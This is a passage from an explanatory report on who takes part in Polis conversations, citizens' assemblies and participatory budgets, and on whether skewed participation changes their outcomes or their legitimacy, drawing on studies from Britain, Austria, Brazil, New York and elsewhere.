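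Tang makes a stronger claim in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with OpenAI*, a transcript of a meeting with the AI company's staff. Tang says Polis doesn't "count the headcount", so 10,000 people who all voted identically would collapse into a single point and could not make a small group disappear. This is true of the final multiplication, where a group's size barely matters, but less clearly true of the step before. Small and colleagues describe a table of votes with one row per participant, and the map's two axes follow the largest differences across all the rows. Ten thousand extra rows would shift the averages from which those differences are measured, and could change which smaller groups the map keeps apart.

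The number of groups also affects a statement's score. A statement with 80% support in every group scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. The software formed two groups in about three-quarters of the conversations for which Gelauff had a figure. It starts each new grouping from the previous one as votes come in, so Gelauff regrouped the final votes of 112 conversations from scratch. The number of groups stayed the same in 70, rose in 33 and fell in nine. Gelauff does not argue that the new groupings are better, but a minority that has its own group in only one version could block a statement only in that version.

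### Do the groups stand for the public?

Gelauff observes that facilitators, journalists and researchers routinely present the groups in a Polis report as a finding about a public. Moats and Tseng question whether the groups describe even the participants very well. They followed the Uber conversation day by day and found that the software reported four groups on the first official day of voting, three on the second and two on the third. It still reported two at the end, and the designers labelled them pro-Uber and anti-Uber. Yet many people in the "anti" group agreed with statements praising Uber's service, and many in the "pro" group wanted insurance and regulation. Moats and Tseng see a spectrum of opinion that the software divided into two groups.

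Moats and Tseng also think that people helped to produce the split. The organisers' opening question could be answered yes or no, and a moderator deleted and reworded statements throughout. Statements plainly for or against Uber became more common slightly after the software had settled on two groups, so seeing themselves displayed as two camps may have encouraged participants to argue that way. Moats and Tseng concede that they can't prove this. Their own maps also leave out disagree votes, which may make opinion look less divided than it was. Figures from Small and colleagues lend them some support. The two axes of the Polis map captured only about 28% of the variation in votes, so much of what people disagreed about never appeared on it.

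Polis's designers reply that it maps opinions and does not measure how common they are. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* defines the groups as subsets of the participants, and Small and colleagues call the result a map for use in later stages of decision-making. On this view, the pro-Uber group's larger size shows nothing about public opinion in Taiwan, and critics who complain that the sample was unrepresentative are wrongly treating Polis as a poll.

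That is a fair answer to anyone who quotes a percentage from Polis as if it were public opinion, but the designers have not always kept to it. Small and colleagues also propose using Polis "in lieu of" traditional surveys, and the Computational Democracy Project promises in a methods guide that Polis "both depicts and produces the public will". On a page about criticisms of its method, the project accepts that people have reasonably asked whether Polis is for surveying a population or for building consensus.

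The reply is much weaker against the problem of missing groups, because a map can omit things too. Saying that a statement has support across groups implies that the relevant groups were present, whatever their size. The organisers of the Uber conversation had good reason to think they were. They had approached both kinds of driver, and Tang recalls that the opening statements included positions distilled from three ministries, the taxi union, Uber and rural transport co-operatives. This works for interests that are organised enough for somebody to think of them, but it would do little for passengers without smartphones, for example. Having the software look for three or more groups, as Moats and Tseng suggest, would also do little for them, because it can only divide the people who take part.

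Tang advises using Polis to set the agenda and a civic lottery when a decision needs a statistically representative group. Organisers can replace anyone who refuses with someone in a similar situation. Because the lottery is expensive, Taiwan keeps it for its most controversial questions. The Computational Democracy Project has published a guide with six strategies for combining Polis with citizens' assemblies.

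## Who accepts an invitation to a citizens' assembly?

Organisers of a citizens' assembly invite people by lottery, so they know how many they asked and how many agreed. They also ask volunteers about traits such as age and education to fill their quotas. This makes it easier to see who is missing than in most Polis conversations, although organisers learn nothing directly about people who ignore the invitation.

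Some people are not on the list from which organisers draw names, most of those invited don't respond, and some of those picked for the panel withdraw or don't turn up.

Organisers can invite only the people on the list they draw names from. For British Columbia's 2004 assembly on electoral reform, they used the provincial voters list, so residents who had not registered to vote could not be invited. According to the B.C. Citizens' Assembly (2003), organisers wrote to 100 men and 100 women in each of 79 districts, 15,800 people in all, or about one registered voter in 135. They wrote to more people in districts where few replied.

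Organisers of Germany's assembly on democracy used municipal population registers, partly because phone directories miss people without a landline, according to Bürgerrat's *How sortition works*. Only German citizens could take part, and some municipalities sent no data, so the organisers invited 4,362 people instead of the planned 5,333. Spada and Peixoto (2025) point out in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* that even official registers can omit immigrants and homeless people.

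### How many people agree

Typically, 2% to 5% of the people contacted are willing to take part, according to practitioners cited in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*. Spada and Peixoto found a median of 4% across 343 events in a database kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Nine in ten of those events had a rate below 11%. The data are rough. About half of the database's entries give no rate, and Spada and Peixoto discarded one entry of 367% and 26 of zero.

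An article in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public, gives a much higher figure, an average of about 15% across all types of assembly. It attributes this to a 2017 study in the *European Journal of Political Research*, without naming the author. The study is probably *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* (Jacquet, 2017), which lists examples from 1% to 30% but gives no average. Smaller and shorter events, such as citizens' juries, often have much higher acceptance rates than full assemblies, so 15% could be a fair average for all of them together, but it is a poor guide to what the organisers of a full assembly should expect.

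| Event | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| G1000, Belgium, 2011 | people who agreed, of people phoned | 3% |
| Climate Citizens Parliament, Belgium, 2015 | volunteers, of people sent a letter | 3% |
| Ontario assembly on electoral reform | positive replies, of letters sent | 5.7% |
| Climate Assembly UK, 2020 | positive replies, of letters sent | 5.8% |
| Dutch Civic Forum on electoral reform | positive replies, of letters sent | 6.2% or 8%, depending on the source |
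| British Columbia assembly, 2004 | positive replies, of letters sent | 7.4% |
| British citizens' juries, average | varies | about 20% |
| Citizens' Assembly on Brexit, 2017 | people who joined the pool, of survey respondents | 23% |
| Eleven Spanish citizens' juries, average | varies | 29.7% |

Much of the variation in acceptance rates comes from what organisers count. Climate Assembly UK, which advised the British Parliament on cutting greenhouse gas emissions, received 1,748 positive replies to 30,000 letters, or 5.8%. But each letter invited everyone aged 16 or over at the address, about two people on average, so 2.9% of the people invited volunteered. The assembly's report gives 3% to 7% as the usual range for British assemblies. If those figures also count letters to households, the range per person would be about half that.

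Spada and Peixoto note that the Brexit assembly could have reported an acceptance rate of either 55% or 23%. Of the 5,000 people contacted, 2,742 were interested in principle and 1,155 agreed to join the pool. All 5,000 had already agreed to answer an opinion survey, so even the lower figure leaves out people who refuse surveys.

The time an event takes only partly explains its acceptance rate. Citizens' juries are short and have high rates, which fits the idea that people avoid long commitments. But the three Belgian events Jacquet studied lasted one day, one weekend and three weekends, and all had rates of about 3%. Two invited people by phone and one by letter. British Columbia's assembly took six weekends for the learning phase alone, yet its rate was more than twice the Belgian one.

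Some advocates expect acceptance rates to rise as assemblies become a regular part of government, and point to Ireland and Belgium. In the OECD data, Spada and Peixoto found rates of 10% and 7.5% for two Irish assemblies but 3% for a Belgian one. An assembly in Georgia had a rate of 44% and one in Bologna 17.5%, although neither Georgia nor Italy had much experience of assemblies.

### Agreeing and turning up

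Some people agree to attend and then don't come. Reported attendance among those selected was 70% for the G1000, 63% in British Columbia and 52% for the Dutch Civic Forum, but these figures probably describe different stages of recruitment. The G1000, a citizens' initiative, aimed to bring 1,000 people to Brussels for a single day, and 704 came.

In British Columbia, organisers drew up to 20 volunteers per district and invited them to a regional meeting to learn what membership involved. The 63% most likely refers to these meetings, because few people dropped out later. *An Assessment of the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform* (Redekop, 2005) reports that eight of the 160 members chosen afterwards withdrew and were replaced. One later vacancy stayed empty.

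If 3% of the people phoned for the G1000 agreed and 70% of those came, about 2% of those contacted attended. The same calculation gives 4.7% for British Columbia and 3% to 4% for the Dutch forum. The G1000 figure is uncertain because Jacquet describes the 3% as the share who accepted in one place and the share who attended in another.

Random invitations can recruit very few people. For the G100, a two-day forum related to citizens' assemblies in the Belgian municipality of Grez-Doiceau, helpers phoned 115 randomly chosen numbers, and three of the people they called came. The other 44 participants had heard about the forum through friends, family or advertisements.

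Organisers can limit the effect of withdrawals by keeping a reserve list. Before its first weekend, Climate Assembly UK replaced people who withdrew with volunteers who matched them as closely as possible on its selection criteria. All but two of the 110 people selected arrived, and attendance never fell below 103, according to the Climate Assembly UK report. Members received £150 per weekend, and the organisers covered their travel, accommodation and, where needed, childcare. A replacement resembles the person who left on the recorded traits, but may differ in whatever made that person leave.

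### Why people decline

Jacquet interviewed 34 people who had declined or failed to attend one of the three Belgian events. Common reasons were that they wanted to keep their free time for family or work, had other plans that day, or doubted that the event would influence anything. Less often, they disliked speaking in groups, distrusted politics altogether or did not feel competent. One construction worker said they would have given an opinion on building a roundabout, but not on how to organise social security.

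These reasons don't all bias a panel equally. Having a wedding to attend that weekend has little to do with a person's politics, so the absence of people who decline for that reason should barely change the range of opinion. People who decline because they think politicians use public participation to manipulate people probably hold different views from those who volunteer. Quotas for age, sex or region would not correct for the absence of those views.

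The interviews cannot show how common each reason is, because Jacquet sought a variety of views rather than a representative sample. Of the 34 interviewees, 18 had some higher education. About 57% of the people approached agreed to an interview, so those who turn down every request of this kind are still missing from the sample.

### Who volunteered for Climate Assembly UK

Six committees of the House of Commons commissioned Climate Assembly UK to consider how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050. Parliament sent the invitations in November 2019, four-fifths of them to addresses picked at random across the country and the rest to addresses in the most deprived areas. Any permanent resident aged 16 or over at those addresses could volunteer, apart from politicians, their staff and a few others. The pool of volunteers numbered 1,727, about 16 for each of the 110 seats.

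*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* examines which groups volunteered more often. Nobody had data on the people who had not replied, so the paper compares the volunteers with 1,915 British respondents to the 2016 European Social Survey, weighted to match the population. It excludes 12 volunteers who gave their gender as "other", because the survey had no such category, leaving 1,715 volunteers.

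People who were highly educated, older, urban, male or non-white joined the pool of volunteers at higher rates, and education had the strongest effect. The researchers estimated each person's chance of joining if invited. In their model everyone starts at 8.8%, and each trait can lower that figure but not raise it. Nearly all the estimates fell between 1% and 8%, so some people were several times as likely to join as others. The researchers then used these estimates in an algorithm for drawing fairer panels.

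The volunteers also stated how concerned they were about climate change, and only four answered "not at all concerned". Based on its share of the population, that group should have had 6.5 of the 110 seats. This implies that about 3,500 of the 60,000 people invited held that view and that roughly one in 900 of them volunteered, compared with one in 35 of everyone invited. The gap is far larger than any the researchers estimated for age, education or the other demographic traits. It is also a skew in opinion on the assembly's subject, which can bias the result.

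Quotas could not fix this because the pool contained too few people who were "not at all concerned" about climate change. According to the assembly's website, Climate Assembly UK selected three people from that group and 16 who were "not very concerned". The first group had only about half its proportional share of seats. The second group's share was about ten seats, so the two groups together had about three seats more than their share. At the same rate of volunteering, organisers would have had to invite about 105,000 people to expect seven volunteers who were "not at all concerned", and then select all of them.

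Pools in other countries are skewed in similar ways. Men, the highly educated and frequent voters were overrepresented among the 2,004 people who registered for Switzerland's 2025 assembly, according to the University of Zurich's *Composition*. The second draw, which also took political orientation into account, corrected most of this, but people with only compulsory schooling and people who seldom vote remained slightly underrepresented in the assembly.

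### Extra letters to deprived areas

British organisers send extra letters to deprived areas because they expect fewer replies from them. In *Diversity, inclusion and intersectionality*, Gill and Lord checked how well this works in two pools of volunteers recruited by post by the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit. For an assembly on British democracy run by University College London in 2021, 20,000 letters produced 344 volunteers. For one on arts and culture in Coventry, 15,000 letters produced 253. Both produced about 1.7 volunteers per 100 letters, less than a third of the rate for Climate Assembly UK, whose members the Sortition Foundation also selected.

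In the London university's pool, the share of people with a higher-education qualification was 2.2 times that in the population. The share with no qualifications, or only the lowest school-level ones, was about 0.3 times that in the population. In Coventry the figures were 2.0 and about 0.4. People with a higher-education qualification were therefore about seven times as likely to volunteer as the least educated group for the university's pool, and about five times as likely in Coventry.

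These ratios are probably a little too high. Gill and Lord compared the volunteers with the 2011 census of England and Wales, which was ten years old at the time of the first assembly, and the share of adults with higher education had probably grown since then. If it had risen from 27% to a third, the ratio of 2.2 would fall to about 1.8, which is still a large skew.

Sending extra letters to deprived areas produced a balanced mix of neighbourhoods among volunteers for the university's assembly. The foundation sent 80% of the letters to random addresses and 20% to addresses in the most deprived three-tenths of areas. Those areas received about 44% of all letters, including some of the random ones, and supplied 33% of the volunteers, close to their 30% share of the population. Their reply rate was only about 60% of the rate elsewhere, so without the extra letters they would have supplied about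 21%.

The mix of education hardly changed, however. More than half of the volunteers from deprived areas had a higher-education qualification, almost the same proportion as in the whole pool. These volunteers were about twice as likely to have higher education as adults in the country as a whole. Gill and Lord compare the proportion among the volunteers with a figure of about 5% for the population of those areas. This exaggerates the gap, because the 5% is the share of deprived neighbourhoods that rank in the top three-tenths for education, not the share of residents with a degree.

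Sending more letters to a deprived area brings in more volunteers, but it doesn't reduce the over-representation of graduates among them. Suppose organisers invite 1,000 people in such an area, of whom 200 are graduates. If 3.5% of the graduates and 0.5% of the others volunteer, the pool gains seven graduates and four others. With twice as many letters, it gains 14 graduates and eight others, so graduates still make up 64% of the area's volunteers.

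The foundation had sometimes used an area's deprivation score and a person's education interchangeably to measure social and economic status, but education makes up only 13.5% of the score. Gill and Lord conclude that a panel balanced only on deprivation would generally be more educated than the population, and that organisers need to balance education, or something that correlates with it within the pool.

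The extra letters also complicate the findings about Climate Assembly UK, which used the same 80–20 split. If it also defined deprived areas the same way, an address in one was about 1.8 times as likely to get a letter as an address elsewhere. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* estimates participation probabilities by assuming that everyone was equally likely to be invited. In England, 15% of non-white people live in the most deprived tenth of areas, compared with 9% of white people, so some of the apparent eagerness of non-white residents may reflect the extra letters. Less educated people are also more likely to live in deprived areas, so they were probably more reluctant to take part than the estimates suggest.

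Balancing ethnicity and education separately can still leave out people with a particular combination of the two. In the university's pool, non-white people with the lowest qualifications appeared at 0.16 times their share of the population, about half the figure for everyone with those qualifications. Coventry's pool showed no such difference overall, but nobody in it was both black and without qualifications. Gill and Lord warn that the samples are too small for firm conclusions. They suggest seeking volunteers directly from such groups, and the foundation has begun exploring combining letters with door-knocking.

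## Does a skewed turnout change what gets decided?

A skew in age, education or income changes a decision only if the people who stay away want different things from those who take part. In participatory budgeting, the best test of whether they do comes from the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul, where adding online voting brought in people who would otherwise have stayed away.

### Online and in-person voters in Rio Grande do Sul

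In June 2014, 1,315,593 people, or 15.2% of residents of voting age and about 12% of all residents, voted on the state's budget. Each of the state's 28 regions had its own ballot of 10 to 20 projects, and voters could pick up to four. People could vote online over four days or in person on one day, often in places such as shopping centres and health centres, where staff approached passers-by. The online and in-person ballots were identical, and about 256,000 people voted online.

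*Does Online Voting Change the Outcome?* first compares online voters with in-person voters. Interviewers surveyed 1,924 in-person voters in Porto Alegre, the state capital, and 95.5% of those approached agreed to answer. A similar survey invitation went to every online voter in the state, and 13.3% accepted. Online voters were younger, more often male and better educated. With other traits held constant, people with an undergraduate degree were 20 percentage points more likely to vote online than people with no formal education, and people with a postgraduate degree were 39 points more likely. Of the online voters who answered, 68.7% said they would not have voted without the online option.

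The researchers then used the official counts, which don't depend on survey responses, to compare each of 440 projects' share of its region's online votes with its share of the in-person votes there. The in-person share accounted for 84% of the variation in the online share, a correlation of about 0.92. Because the online voters were better off, the researchers also checked whether they gave less support to the 44 projects that clearly redistributed money, such as low-income housing. Their support was 0.14 points lower, with a standard error of 0.54, so the difference could easily be zero.

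In-person voters outnumbered online voters by about four to one, so even a large disagreement between the two groups would have had a limited effect on the total. If a project won 10% of online votes and 5% of in-person votes, its combined share would be about 6%. A difference that small could still decide between two nearly tied projects, and a high correlation across 440 projects doesn't rule that out.

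Such different people may have voted so similarly for several reasons. Most of the projects paid for things like hospitals and police equipment, which may not divide people by class, although the redistributive projects showed no clear divide either. The public meetings that drew up the ballots may have filtered out divisive ideas. People who bother to vote on a budget may also share a public spirit that matters more than their age or education. The researchers think the most plausible explanation is that voters knew very little about the projects. Voters had no party labels to guide them, and many online voters commented that the state had hardly publicised the vote. Both groups favoured projects that were near the top of the ballot or had longer descriptions.

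If that explanation is right, the result is less reassuring than it looks, because people who rely on the same shortcuts will vote alike even if they want different things. The researchers estimate that moving a project from first to twentieth place on the ballot would lower its vote share by about 1.5 percentage points. That is a large drop when the average project on a ballot of 10 to 20 gets only 5% to 10% of the votes. Better-informed voters might disagree more.

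The other limit is that the comparison includes only people who voted. The closest to non-voters are the online voters who would not otherwise have voted, but they had heard about the vote and cared enough to log on. An automated phone survey on the day of the vote reached some people who had not voted.

| Trait | Non-voters | In-person voters | Online voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| University degree | 17.6% | 13.9% | 25.0% |
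| Income under 750 reais | 21.8% | 26.0% | 15.5% |
| Women | 49.9% | 55.5% | 46.5% |
| Aged 16 to 29 | 32.9% | 24.9% | 28.3% |

On education, income and sex, non-voters fall between the two groups of voters. Since those groups chose much the same projects, non-voters with similar traits might have chosen them too. This is weak evidence, because only about 2% of the people called completed the survey, and only 163 online voters started it. Another phone survey gives it some support. In that survey, 78% of non-voters said they hadn't known about the vote, and not voting for that reason reveals little about a person's opinions.

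### Low turnout without a skew

Low turnout can change which projects win even if the nonvoters are a random selection. Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, recruited just over 1,800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to vote in four mock elections on projects taken from real ones. They counted random subsets of the ballots, 200 times for each version of the election, and recorded which projects won.

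The result depended heavily on the counting rule. Nearly all cities fund projects in order of votes received until the money runs out, skipping any that no longer fit. Under this "greedy" rule, the winners often changed from one subset to the next. The method of equal shares instead gives each voter an equal share of the budget and funds a project only if its supporters can cover its cost from their combined shares. Under this method the winners rarely changed, but expensive projects seldom won.

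Each version of the election had only about 58 usable ballots, and the subsets contained between 10 and 40. Random absence would matter much less in a city with thousands of voters. But the effect of a skew doesn't shrink as the number of voters grows, and Fairstein and colleagues concede that real absence is unlikely to be random. Equal shares would not correct a skew, since a group that doesn't vote gets no share of the budget to spend.

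### Where the money went in New York

Another approach is to look at what cities fund after they adopt participatory budgeting. In *Does Participatory Budgeting Change the Share of Public Funding to Low Income Neighborhoods?*, Shybalkina and Bifulco (2019) compared how building and equipment spending changed over the same period in New York council districts that had adopted it and in districts that adopted it later. If spending would otherwise have changed in the same way in both groups, any difference between the changes is the effect of adopting participatory budgeting.

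Within the adopting districts, census tracts (small areas used to count the population) in the next-to-lowest income group gained more funding than similar tracts in the comparison districts, but the lowest-income tracts did not. This fits the finding that poor New Yorkers were much better represented in budget votes than in council elections but still underrepresented compared with the census. It doesn't prove that turnout was the cause, because the poorest areas may also have had fewer residents proposing projects, or fewer buildings and streets that qualified for this kind of money.

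The kinds of projects changed too. Public Agenda's *Shifting Priorities* reports that, after adoption, districts put larger shares of this money into schools, street and traffic improvements, and public housing, and smaller shares into parks and recreation. The larger share for public housing is surprising if the poorest tracts gained nothing. Other spending in those tracts may have fallen, or some of the housing may be in slightly better-off areas.

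Neither turnout nor who votes affects how much money each district gets. Council members fund the process from their own allocations, typically up to $1 million per district, so it moves no money from rich districts to poor ones, according to *Does participatory budgeting alter public spending*, an article from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb).

### When the subject is contested

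Playgrounds and street repairs may not divide people much, but some subjects do, and a few researchers have compared volunteers' opinions on these with the wider population's. In the summer of 2003, the British government held a national debate, GM Nation?, on whether to allow commercial growing of genetically modified crops. More than 36,000 people filled in an open questionnaire, and the debate seemed to show overwhelming opposition. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making*, compared these responses with a representative sample of 1,363 people's answers to equivalent questions. Interviewers visited the sample at home in the weeks after the debate ended, according to Ipsos' *GM Food*.

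In the survey, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and about two in five did neither (FoodNavigator, *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report*, 2004). Many people saw possible benefits as well as risks. The 36,000 questionnaires therefore made the public look more hostile and more certain than it was.

The survey still matched them on some important points. Opponents outnumbered supporters by almost three to one, and 85% thought too little was known about the long-term effects on health. As in the debate, most wanted regulators independent of government. The open questionnaire would have correctly shown a minister which side was larger, but it would have missed the large number of people who had yet to take a side.

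A surge of new participants is harder to interpret, because opinion may be changing at the same time. In May 2020, the city of Austin, Texas, was asking residents online how they would divide its budget when police in Minneapolis killed George Floyd. Daily responses rose from below 100 to more than 1,000, and most of the new respondents wanted to cut police funding. Gelauff and Goel, who helped to design the exercise, conclude in *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (2023) that people had changed their minds. The demographics of the respondents could not account for the shift. A year later, a new exercise drew 1,237 people whose demographics resembled those of respondents before the killing, and support for further cuts persisted.

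That persistence is good evidence that some opinions had changed, but it can't show how much of the 2020 swing came from activists joining. Respondents in both years had chosen to take part, as Gelauff and Goel acknowledge, so their opinions could still be skewed even where demographics matched. The exercise limited the effect of any skew by preventing respondents from cutting a department's budget by more than 5%. The combined responses favoured a 3% cut to the police budget, and the city announced a 2.5% cut soon afterwards. The council later approved a larger cut, then mostly reversed it when Texas began to penalise cities that cut police spending.

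The clearest measurement of a skew in opinion comes from an Austrian assembly on wealth inequality, the Good Council for Redistribution. The heiress Marlene Engelhorn started it in 2024 and gave it 25 million euros to distribute. Organisers invited 10,000 randomly chosen residents, and an algorithm picked 50 members from those who volunteered. For *The Good Council* (2025), Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues surveyed the members, 305 volunteers whom the algorithm had not picked, and a separate sample of 1,002 residents. Comparing the unpicked volunteers with the general sample shows how volunteers differ from other people, and comparing them with the members shows the effect of taking part.

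The researchers scored support for taxes on wealth and inheritance at 1 for people who wanted both, 0.5 for one and 0 for neither. The general sample averaged 0.76, and the volunteers who were not picked averaged 0.93. A gap of 0.11 remained after adjusting for traits such as age, education and income. Volunteers also wanted wealth spread more equally and were more active in politics. The 50 members closely matched the population across 35 demographic and attitudinal categories but still supported the taxes more than the general sample did.

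Six weekends of discussion did not change that. Afterwards, the members favoured the taxes as much as the volunteers who were not picked did. Discussion did lead the members to agree on the details. Of those who answered afterwards, 87% wanted a wealth tax that exempted the first million euros, a figure the council's website had already presented.

These estimates are imperfect because only about a fifth of the unpicked volunteers agreed to join the study and the general sample was not random. It is unclear whether the skew affected what the council did. The general sample's average score of 0.76 means that at least 76% of those who answered supported one or both of the taxes, so a typical group of Austrians would probably have backed them too. The members gave most of the 25 million euros to existing charities and civic projects. Nobody convened a second council with a more typical mix of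 opinions to see whether it would have chosen differently.

### Do people accept decisions made by an unrepresentative group?

A skew can also matter without changing any decision, if it makes other people less willing to accept the result. Assemblies are vulnerable to this because much of their appeal is that the members are ordinary people. *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* reports that members of Lisbon's citizens' assembly, which did not use quotas or reserved seats, more often had white-collar jobs and more formal education, and in those respects resembled elected politicians. The study also sets up an experiment in which people judge an assembly described as having the Lisbon assembly's actual class make-up, as reflecting the city's class diversity, or without any mention of class. The researchers expect people to like assemblies in general but to trust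 them less when most members are well off.

In an experiment in Ireland in late 2022, 1,308 adults each read one of six accounts of how the country's parliament had decided whether to pay everyone a basic income. The decision always went against the reader's own view, because people who get what they want rarely object to the process. In one account, parliament decided alone. In another, it first consulted a citizens' assembly that closely mirrored the population. In the other four, the assembly had too many graduates, or too many people who initially disagreed with the reader, by either 5 or 20 percentage points.

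The assembly that mirrored the population raised the perceived fairness of the process by 0.17, about 60% of a standard deviation, compared with parliament deciding alone. The gain fell to 0.09 when the assembly had 5 points too many graduates, and to 0.08 when it had 5 points too many opponents of the respondent's view. It disappeared when the excess of opponents reached 20 points. Having 20 points too many graduates reduced the gain somewhat more than having 5 did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Graduates disliked an excess of graduates as much as other people did.

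The same year, Luxembourg held a national climate assembly with 60 members, and researchers told about 2,250 residents either one of six true facts about its make-up or nothing. Some learned that 36% of the members had no more than an upper secondary education, compared with 46% of the population. Others learned that government supporters were overrepresented, at 80% of members compared with 60% of the population, or that the share of members with only Luxembourg citizenship exactly matched the population's. Residents rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to accept an assembly's recommendations. Those told nothing averaged 6.2, and none of the six facts changed the average significantly.

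Some groups did react. People who had doubted assemblies scored 6.4 after hearing that the share of citizens matched, compared with 5.9 among doubters who had heard nothing. Supporters of assemblies became less willing to accept the recommendations when they learned that less educated people were underrepresented, or that people with pro-climate views or supporters of the government were overrepresented. Splitting a sample can produce differences by chance, but four of the 12 comparisons (six facts for each of two groups) passed the usual 5% test, when chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one. The effects are probably not all accidents, but each needs repeating.

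The two experiments measured acceptance in different circumstances. Every Irish reader had just lost, and so had a reason to find fault with the assembly, whereas the Luxembourg residents were judging recommendations that had not yet been written. People may care about a skew mainly when it could explain why they lost. Both experiments also gave people exact figures. Residents seldom see these outside an experiment, so an assembly with a large skew may keep its reputation until a critic publicises the figures.

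### When a skew is most likely to change the outcome

By the bias formula, the error in a result is likely to be largest when people take part because of their opinion on the question, as many who answered the GM Nation? questionnaire probably did. Lack of concern may also be why so few people who were unconcerned about climate change volunteered for Climate Assembly UK.

The error must also be big enough to change the winner. Suppose a share s of the population supports a proposal, and supporters are r times as likely to take part as opponents. Supporters outnumber opponents among the participants if r × s is greater than 1 − s, or equivalently if s is greater than 1 / (1 + r).

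| How much likelier supporters are to take part (r) | Lowest true support that can win a majority |
|---|---|
| Equally likely (1) | just over 50% |
| 1.1 times | just over 47.6% |
| 1.5 times | just over 40% |
| 2 times | just over 33.3% |
| 5 times | just over 16.7% |

If supporters are 1.5 times as likely as opponents to take part, a proposal with 45% public support will win, but one with 35% support will still lose. If a proposal already has majority support, the same skew will exaggerate the majority without changing the result. So Austrian volunteers could be well to one side of public opinion on wealth taxes and still, perhaps, reach the conclusion most Austrians would have reached.

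Participatory budgets are more exposed to skewed turnout, because a project needs only more votes than its rivals, not a majority. A project with 10,000 supporters, 4% of whom vote, would tie at 400 votes with one that has 20,000 supporters, 2% of whom vote. Where a few thousand votes are enough to win, as in Brno, a well-organised club or school could change the result. The risk is smaller when voters know little about the projects and have no strong reason to turn out for any of them, as seems to have been the case in Rio Grande do Sul.

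Some assemblies look for agreement. The Good Council, for example, decided by consent, so a member with a serious objection could halt a proposal until the others had dealt with it. Under such a rule, an underrepresented group can still block a proposal it can't accept, as long as it has at least one seat.

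## Can outreach, payment and easier voting bring in those who stay away?

To widen participation, organisers pay people, rewrite invitations, knock on doors or make voting easier. Participation can rise without the skew shrinking, though organisers often treat a higher rate as a sign that it has shrunk. Britain's extra letters to deprived areas, for example, brought in more volunteers there, but graduates were no less over-represented among them. A measure reduces the skew only if it works better on the people who were staying away than on those who already came.

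### What €1,200 a weekend bought in Austria

The Good Council for Redistribution, the assembly that gave away €25 million of Marlene Engelhorn's inheritance, paid far more than usual. Its 50 members each received €1,200 per weekend for six weekends, about €360,000 in total. The organisers based the fee on local wages plus a weekend supplement. Members of Austria's national climate assembly got €100. The Good Council also provided interpreters, childcare and companions for disabled members.

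*Participation in the Good Council* (Haselmayer, 2025) gives the fullest account of the recruitment. Haselmayer oversaw the selection of members, and Engelhorn paid for the data collection. Based on earlier assemblies, about 5% of the 10,000 people invited were expected to register, but 1,424 (14.2%) did.

The skew was still large. In the table, a ratio of 1 means a group registered in proportion to its share of the population. A group's estimated rate is its ratio multiplied by 14.2%.

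| Group | Registered | Ratio to population share | Estimated rate among those invited | Panel seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University degree | 502 | 2.27 | 32% | 8 |
| Compulsory schooling only | 126 | 0.38 | 5% | 12 |
| Highest-income quarter | 498 | 1.40 | 20% | 13 |
| Lowest-income quarter | 212 | 0.60 | 9% | 13 |
| Aged 60 or over | 267 | 0.60 | 9% | 16 |
| Born in Turkey or former Yugoslavia | 47 | 0.33 | 5% | 3 |
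| Think wealth is unfairly distributed | 1,231 | 1.15 | 16% | 38 |
| Think wealth is fairly distributed | 191 | 0.55 | 8% | 12 |

Graduates were about six times as likely to register as people with only compulsory schooling. The two British pools that Gill and Lord examined had similar gaps, fivefold and sevenfold, although the education categories differ. But even the least educated Austrians registered at roughly the rate organisers usually expect from the whole population.

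It is hard to say how much of this was due to the fee, because everyone invited was offered the same amount and there is no comparison group. People may also have been drawn by the council's opening press conference, which the BBC and the *New York Times* covered, or by the chance to give away a fortune, which few assemblies offer.

The large pool did make it easier to assemble a balanced panel. Organisers set quotas on nine traits, and the finished panel differed from the population by an average of 1.5 percentage points per category. Enough people with only compulsory schooling registered to fill their 12 seats ten times over. At a 5% response rate with the same skew, about 44 such people would have registered, still enough for the 12 seats. But the extra volunteers made it easier to meet all the quotas at once, and let organisers choose by lot within a scarce group instead of taking nearly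 everyone in it.

In the interview *Putting faith in randomness and personal contact*, the practitioner Linus Strothmann describes the danger of giving a seat to everyone who volunteers from a group. If an ethnic group should have 20 of 100 seats but only 15 of its members reply to a mailing of 3,000 letters, all 15 get a seat. Because so few replied, they are probably unlike the rest of their group. With more replies, organisers can choose among a group's volunteers, though these may still differ from its other members.

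Sending more letters would have been a cheaper way to get a pool of that size. At a 5% response rate, about 28,500 letters would have produced as many volunteers. Even at €2 each, the 18,500 extra letters would have cost €37,000, whereas paying €1,200 instead of €100 cost about €330,000. High pay may still be worthwhile because some people lose wages when they give up a weekend. It may also have helped to keep members coming. One dropped out before the first weekend and another missed it, but nobody left after that.

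### Who cared about the money

Just before the first meeting, 302 people who had registered, most of whom had not been picked for the panel, rated how important five motives were to them. Nearly all were interested in the topic, and about two-thirds were strongly interested. Pay ranked last. It was important to 29% of the volunteers who had not been picked and 42% of panel members, though Haselmayer suspects that people play down money because it sounds less noble.

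Only 8% of unemployed people said that pay did not matter at all, compared with 22% of employed people and 34% of pensioners. Among those least interested in politics, 40% rated it "somewhat important", twice the share among the most interested. People who underestimated how much of Austria's wealth the richest 1% own also cared more about pay. Wealthier and more politically interested people were more likely to call the topic very important. Women and parents felt a stronger duty to take part once selected, and younger people were keener on new experiences.

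Haselmayer infers that good pay could attract groups who usually stay away, and that organisers could stress different motives to different people. Consistent with the first point, unemployed people were slightly overrepresented among those who registered. However, with employment, wealth and attitudes held constant, better-educated volunteers gave pay more weight than less educated ones, and wealth made no significant difference. The survey covered only people who had registered, so it can't show whether the fee appealed to invited people who hadn't.

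### A quota on opinion

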